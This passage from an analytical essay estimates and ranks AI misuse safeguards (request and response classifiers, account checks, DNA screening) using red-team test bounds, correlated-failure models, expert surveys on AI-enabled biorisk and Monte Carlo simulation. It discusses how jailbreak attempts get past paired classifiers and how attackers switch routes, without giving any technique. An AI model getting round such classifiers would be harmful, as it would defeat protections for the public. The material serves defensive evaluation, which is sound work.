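With partly informed attackers, perfecting a safeguard on the first route raises the total risk slightly, by 3.3 units. One attacker in six underrates the second route and stays on the first, where the safeguards stop nearly everyone. If the safeguard were perfect, these attackers would switch to the second route and do more harm. This increase doesn't justify leaving a safeguard weak, because it depends on the analyst's guess about how attackers judge the routes. But it shows that a stronger safeguard on one route can raise the total risk, an effect that wouldn't appear in an event tree with fixed attackers.

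The assumption that attackers don't adapt is reasonable when a change to the safeguards is brief or secret, such as when a classifier fails for an afternoon. It is also reasonable for people who use whatever tool they already have and wouldn't look for another. It is a poor assumption when the developer announces a permanent change.

The best-responding model suits well-funded groups that can test several systems before they commit themselves. It is also the easiest to calculate, because the analyst needs no theory of attackers' mistakes. But it assumes that attackers want exactly what the defender wants to avoid. The National Academies point out that if attackers have a different aim, the defender does better than the model predicts.

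Most attackers are probably partly informed, so a model that treats them that way is the most realistic, but it also needs the most guesswork. Rios Insua, Banks and Rios (2016), in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, point out that opponents may follow different kinds of reasoning, and that some may behave at random. An analyst can give each kind a weight, but has little evidence for choosing the weights, because few people who misuse AI explain how they chose their method.

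In this example B ranks first under all three models, so a developer can prioritize it without deciding which model is right. The decision about C depends on the model. The committee called its defender-attacker-defender model very conservative because it involves preparing for the worst attack. The model is conservative about total harm but not about how safeguards rank. An analyst who assumes that every attacker can already find the better route will give C no value, although C prevents 10 units of harm a year if attackers have no other route.

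## How far can the ranking be trusted when effectiveness is poorly known?

In the running example, the request classifier (A) fails on exactly 20% of attempts, the response classifier (B) on 10% and the account checks (C) on 50%. Real developers can only estimate these rates from test results and experts' guesses, and the estimates can be wrong enough to change the ranking.

### How many tests it takes

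Suppose a red team makes n attempts against a safeguard and none gets through. If the true failure probability is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about:

3 / n

If a safeguard never fails in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n, because a higher probability would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. A hundred clean trials are therefore still consistent with a failure probability of 3%. To show that two classifiers fail together on fewer than 1 attempt in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials in which no attempt gets past both. If one attempt gets through, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in all.

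Testing the classifiers separately takes 600 trials instead of 30,000, but only if they can be assumed to fail independently. If each classifier has no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure probability is 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000 for both failing together, but without independence the trials show only that this happens on at most about 1% of attempts.

The trials also have to be independent. A red team that tries each of 300 jailbreaks on 100 dangerous questions has made 30,000 attempts. But if a jailbreak that fails on one question nearly always fails on the others, those attempts provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials would, and the bound is again 1%.

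A removal effect is often easier to measure than the residual risk, because more attempts get through when a safeguard is missing. Suppose none of 300 test attempts gets past A, B and C together, and 30 of another 300 get through when the developer switches B off in a test system. The residual risk is then between 0 and 10 units, and the risk without B is between about 70 and 140. B's removal effect is therefore roughly 60 to 140 units, which is imprecise but clearly large. The ratio of the two risks (the risk achievement worth) is at least 7 and has no upper limit, because the residual risk could be almost zero. The difference is therefore the safer measure to report when tests with all the safeguards on find no failures.

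Reactor engineers have long had to estimate joint failures that they have rarely or never seen. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, discuss a system of four identical components with 36 recorded failures. One component failed in 35 of these cases, two failed together in one, and three or four never failed together. The analyst combines this record with a prior, which states what the analyst believed before seeing the data:

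estimated share = (n + s × t) / (N + s)

Here N is the total number of recorded failures, n is the number of the kind in question, t is the analyst's initial guess at its share, and s is the number of observations the guess counts as. For failures of all four components, n is zero. An analyst who starts with a guess of 0.005 and counts it as ten observations estimates a share of 0.001. One who starts by assuming the four outcomes are equally likely, and counts that as four observations, estimates 0.025. The two estimates differ by a factor of 23 even though they use the same record.

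Troffaes and colleagues call this kind of variation "somewhat alarming". They propose using a set of priors, with s between 1 and 10, and reporting the lowest and highest results. If the analyst allows any initial guess from 0 to 1, their formula gives a share between 0 and 0.03 when s is 1, and between 0 and 0.22 when s is 10. Similarly, if a developer has seen no prompt beat both classifiers in a few dozen tries, any single figure for the classifiers' joint failures would come mostly from the developer's own assumptions.

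### When the testers are not the attackers

The 3/n bound applies only to attempts like the ones in the test. Red-team testers are usually specialists doing authorized work on fixed-term contracts. A real attacker may be less skilled than any of them, or may have a year to work and friends who share techniques. These differences can make the measured failure probability too high or too low, so a developer can't correct for them by adding a fixed margin.

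Developers often choose strong testers on purpose, so that any error overstates the risk, but this can also change the ranking. In the earlier example with two kinds of attacker, skilled attackers get past A on 0.6 of attempts and past B on 0.3, while the figures for everyone else are 0.1 and 0.05. If C fails on half of attempts whoever makes them, the removal effects depend on the mix:

| Share of attempts from skilled attackers | Remove A | Remove B | Remove C |
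|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| One in five | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 60 | 210 | 90 |

C, the account checks, ranks last against the real mix of attackers, where one in five attempts comes from a skilled attacker, but second against a test team of only experts. Experts beat both classifiers more often, which leaves more attempts for the account checks to stop. A and C swap places when skilled attackers make 40% of the attempts. A developer should therefore record the results for each kind of tester separately and weight them by the expected mix of attackers, even though that mix is a guess.

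Testing a safeguard repeatedly against one attack doesn't show how well it works against a different one. The guard classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment let through 3% of one automated attack and 19% of another. More trials of the first attack would have made the 3% estimate more precise without helping to predict the second rate.

### Safeguards that are hard to test

A red team can test a classifier on thousands of prompts in a day. It can't test deterrence that way because the testers have nothing to fear from the police, and logs don't show who decided against an attack. Reporting offenders to the police is nearly as hard to evaluate, because a developer can count its reports but seldom learns what the reported users would have done otherwise.

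The developer could partly test deterrence by taking users who trigger a mild alarm, warning a random half of them that it reports serious cases, and comparing how the two halves behave. This would measure the warning's effect on people who had already tried something suspicious, but not on those who never opened an account.

This difficulty tempts analysts to leave deterrence out, which biases the ranking towards safeguards that produce data. In the earlier example of deterrence, C's removal effect depended on how many people would attempt misuse without it. Omitting deterrence amounts to assuming that this number is exactly 20 a year. Entering a range instead, such as 20 to 60, gives C an effect of 10 to 50 units, which shows that C could rank above or below A, whose effect is 40 units.

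The bias can also grow over time. If classifiers rank highly because the developer has tested them, they get more funding, and some of it pays for further tests.

### Correlation from ignorance

Suppose a developer buys two classifiers from the same supplier and hasn't tested either. If the supplier is good, each fails on 0.02 of attempts. If the supplier is bad, each fails on 0.38. The developer thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the expected failure probability of each classifier is 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 gives a joint failure probability of 0.04, but this is wrong even if the classifiers fail independently in both cases. The correct figure is:

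(0.02² + 0.38²) / 2 = 0.072

Simple multiplication gives the wrong answer because it includes cases in which one classifier is good and the other is bad, which can't happen here. In the developer's estimate, the classifiers have a correlation of about 0.2, which comes entirely from uncertainty about how good the supplier is.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula for attempts that differ in difficulty also averages a square, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose instead that the developer knows the classifiers well, and that each fails with probability 0.02 on half of all attempts and 0.38 on the other half. The expected joint failure is again 0.072. Sending 1,000 attempts through both classifiers would separate the two explanations:

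| | Expected to pass each classifier | Expected to pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown supplier, good case | 20 | 0.4 |
| Unknown supplier, bad case | 380 | 144 |
| Attempts that differ in difficulty | 200 | 72 |

Testing quickly removes correlation that comes from not knowing whether the supplier is bad. If ten attempts in a row fail to get past one of the supplier's classifiers, the probability that the supplier is bad drops from 50% to about 1%. When the correlation comes from attempts differing in difficulty, more testing measures the joint failures more precisely but doesn't reduce them. To reduce them, the developer has to change the classifiers or add a safeguard that tends to miss different attempts.

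Uncertainty shared by several safeguards can affect the total residual risk far more than the ranking. Suppose the failure probabilities of A and B are equally likely to be both a tenth of their usual values or both 1.9 times those values. The average residual risk is then 18 units instead of 10. With the lower failure probabilities, the removal effects are 4.9 units for A, 9.9 for B and 0.1 for C. With the higher ones, they are 58.9, 153.9 and 36.1. The ranking is B, A, C in both cases.

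### What experts expect from model safeguards and DNA screening

Nobody can run trials of an epidemic. For harms like this, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts where data are lacking. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change in various circumstances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of the median expert:

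| Circumstances | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

Removing both measures together from the last case therefore adds 0.85 percentage points. The summary gives no separate figure for either measure, so we can't tell which matters more. Suppose screening alone would lower the risk to 0.5% and model safeguards alone to 1.1%. Removing screening would then add 0.7 points, and removing the model safeguards only 0.1. Swapping the two figures would reverse the ranking, but the published total with both measures in place would still be 0.4%.

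Each of the two measures also combines more than one safeguard. The measure for models includes protection against jailbreaks and a rule that developers must keep the weights of the most capable models private. The measure for DNA orders is a legal requirement in major economies to check both customers and sequences. No single developer could adopt or drop either measure as a whole, so even separate figures would be more useful to a government than to a company ranking its own classifiers.

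Subtracting one median from another can mislead as well. Suppose three experts put the risk without a safeguard at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the risk with it at 0.9%, 0.1% and 2.9%. The medians are 2% and 0.9%, which suggests that the safeguard lowers the risk by 1.1 percentage points. But two of the three experts think it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points. It is better to calculate the removal effect from each expert's own answers and then take the median.

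The sample may not be typical of experts either. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a forum post, reports that the researchers invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Those who accepted probably worry about the subject more than those who declined, which would raise the estimates of risk. The post concludes that the survey should hardly change anyone's mind. That seems right for the 0.3% baseline but somewhat harsh for comparisons between safeguards, since a person who overestimates every risk can still rank the safeguards correctly.

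The experts underestimated AI progress. Most of them thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, months after the survey. This gives us reason to distrust the experts' timelines, but it doesn't show whether they misjudged how effective the safeguards are.

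### A laboratory trial and what forecasters made of it

The institute later checked some forecasts against an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks like those needed to reconstruct a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

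| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. However, only 17 of the forecasters were virologists, and the comparison is based on one experiment.

The trial's percentages correspond to only about five successes in one group and four in the other, so its estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% range between cutting the success rate to about a fifth of what it would be without AI and nearly tripling it. The result is good evidence against the large improvement that the virologists and biosecurity experts feared from those models, but it can't rule out a moderate one, and it doesn't cover later models.

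Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of the 2025 study. In the first survey, a quarter of the forecasters had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap that was much narrower the second time. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign of growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so part of the agreement may be conformity.

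Results like these affect the ranking because safeguards inside an AI service prevent only the harm that depends on AI's help, whereas DNA screening also stops attackers who never use AI. Suppose attackers would cause 30 units of harm a year without AI, and AI's help would add U units. Suppose also that screening stops half of all the harm, and a classifier cuts the part AI adds by 80%. With both in place, removing screening adds 15 + 0.1U units of harm and removing the classifier adds 0.4U, so the classifier ranks first only if U is above 50. An analyst who followed the virologists would be more likely to put the classifier first, while one who followed the trial might well put screening first.

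### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI's cyber study of December 2025 is the most detailed attempt so far to carry experts' uncertainty through a whole model of AI misuse. Murray and colleagues applied SaferAI's six-step procedure to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They compared a baseline in which AI gave attackers no real help with one case in which AI was as capable as the best models in October 2025 and another in which it could solve every task in two standard sets of hacking problems.

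Nine human experts estimated one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. That alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight, the team used a language model playing five imaginary experts, and one human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

At the 2025 level of ability, estimated harm rose in seven scenarios and fell in two (espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms). Part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. A baseline estimate with a best guess of 10 might average 20 because of a long upper tail. If a simulated expert raised the best guess to 12 but gave a narrow, symmetrical range, the average would fall to 12, and AI would appear to have reduced the harm. Murray and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggest that it combined with a real expectation that current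 AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers.

To find out where the changes came from, the team calculated Shapley values on the logarithm of the risk for four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. The risk is the product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio by which it changed. The team then divided each value by the total of all four, ignoring minus signs, to make scenarios of different sizes comparable.

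An invented case shows how the shares add up. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves the attempts unchanged, quadruples the chance of success and halves the damage, so that harm rises fourfold:

| Factor | Change | Logarithm (base 2) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | × 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Attempts per attacker | × 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Chance of success | × 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Damage | × 0.5 | −1 | −25% |
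| Total | × 4 | 2 | 50% |

The shares add up to 50%, or to 100% if the minus sign is ignored. The chance of success on its own would have raised harm fourfold, as much as all the factors together, so its 50% share does not mean that it caused half of the extra harm. In the published results for espionage at the 2025 level, all four factors fell, so the signed shares add up to −100%.

The same method also divides credit among safeguards reasonably. In the original example, A cuts the harm by a factor of 5, B by 10 and C by 2. Their logarithmic shares are 35%, 50% and 15%, compared with 36%, 44% and 20% for the ordinary Shapley values. The logarithmic shares don't depend on the order in which the safeguards are added, but the formula fails once the model has a second scenario, because the total harm is no longer a single product.

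No single factor was the main cause in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any of them. These results show where AI might add harm, which helps people who defend computer networks. They don't rank an AI developer's safeguards, because the study assumes that attackers have full use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets full use. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since attackers stopped by the safeguards can still attack without AI. A single factor would also give only the effect of removing all the safeguards at once.

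The uncertainty was very wide. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the human experts' estimates were so skewed that more than three-quarters of the simulated totals fell below the average. A minority of very bad outcomes largely determined that average. The human experts also expected far larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Most of this disagreement was about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average.

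The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because the simulated experts were too alike. If so, a ranking built on their estimates would look more certain than it should.

### Drawing every input at once

Monte Carlo simulation can show how much this uncertainty affects the ranking. For each random draw of the inputs, the analyst calculates the risk with all the safeguards in place and with each one removed, and ranks the safeguards. After thousands of draws, the analyst reports how often each safeguard came first, second and so on.

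Using the same draw for every removal is essential. Suppose the harm without safeguards is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 units a year. Removing A then adds either 4 or 400 units, and removing C adds either 1 or 100. A's effect is four times C's whichever total is right, but an analyst who looked only at these ranges, which overlap a great deal, might say that A and C can't be ranked. If the analyst drew the total separately for each removal, C would come out ahead a quarter of the time, whenever A got the low total and C the high one.

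Inputs that depend on a common unknown also need to vary together. If A and B come from the same supplier, each draw should make both good or both bad. Murray and colleagues similarly take all the factors in a draw from a single expert, so that one person's general pessimism doesn't cancel out another's optimism.

### When the account checks overtake the request classifier

In the running example, C overtakes A once the correlation (φ) between the two classifiers passes 0.25. This threshold depends on C's failure probability, q. If J is the fraction of attempts that get past both classifiers, the removal effects are:

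Remove A: 1,000 × q × (0.1 − J)

Remove C: 1,000 × (1 − q) × J

The two effects are equal when J = 0.1 × q. If q = 0.5, that means J = 0.05, which corresponds to φ = 0.25.

Stated without φ, the result is that C overtakes A when A fails on more than a fraction q of the attempts that get past B. In the example, C is worth more than A if A fails on over half of those attempts. Developers can measure A's failure rate on them by collecting the attempts that get past B and sending them to A.

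Estimating φ takes many attempts because only about 10 in every 100 beat B. If A misses 5 of those 10, the estimate is 0.25, with a 95% range of roughly 0 to 0.5, which is too wide to show whether A or C ranks higher. With 1,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 0.17 to 0.33.

Besides chance, the choice of attack and the unit counted can cause errors in φ. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, φ varied by only 0.1 between repeated runs of one attack, which is precise enough to place a pair of safeguards well above 0.25. But their second attack roughly halved the average φ, to 0.30, and both figures count tasks rather than prompts, so neither is the φ that a risk model needs. A developer who tests with the wrong attack or counts the wrong thing can therefore get a precise value on the wrong side of the threshold.

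Dropping the wrong safeguard adds little unnecessary harm when φ is near the threshold of 0.25. The difference between the effects of A and C, in units of harm, is 120 times the distance between φ and 0.25. If φ is estimated at 0.2 but is really 0.33, a developer who relies on the estimate and drops C instead of A adds about 10 more units of harm than necessary. If φ is really 0.5, the same mistake adds 30 more than necessary.

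### How often each safeguard holds each rank

Suppose the developer is sure of A's and B's failure probabilities but not of C's or of the correlation φ. The correlation is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, and C's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. This makes 15 equally likely combinations, few enough to work out by hand.

| | First | Second | Third | Average removal effect |
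|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 28 |
| B | 93% | 7% | 0% | 78 |
| C | 7% | 33% | 60% | 22 |

The developer can be confident about protecting B, but the order of A and C is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A list of the average effects would not have shown this.

The percentages should be reported with the average effects, because they don't show how much harm is at stake. Suppose a fourth safeguard, a promise to report offenders, probably deters nobody, but there is a 10% chance that removing it would add 600 units of harm. In nine draws out of ten, it ranks below a safeguard whose removal always adds 40 units. But removing it adds 60 units on average, so a developer who wants to keep expected harm low should give it priority. This pattern is likely for safeguards that matter mainly in rare disasters, and those safeguards are often the ones nobody has been able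 to test.

The same calculation can help the developer choose what to test next. The developer's best guess about the order of A and C has a 60% chance of being right. Learning the exact value of φ would raise that to 73% on average, and learning C's failure probability would raise it to 80%. C's failure probability matters more because it changes how high φ must be for C to overtake A. If C fails on 30% of attempts, φ must exceed 0.08, and if C fails on 70%, φ must exceed 0.42. A developer who can fund only one more study should therefore test the account checks, even though the doubt seemed to be about the classifiers.
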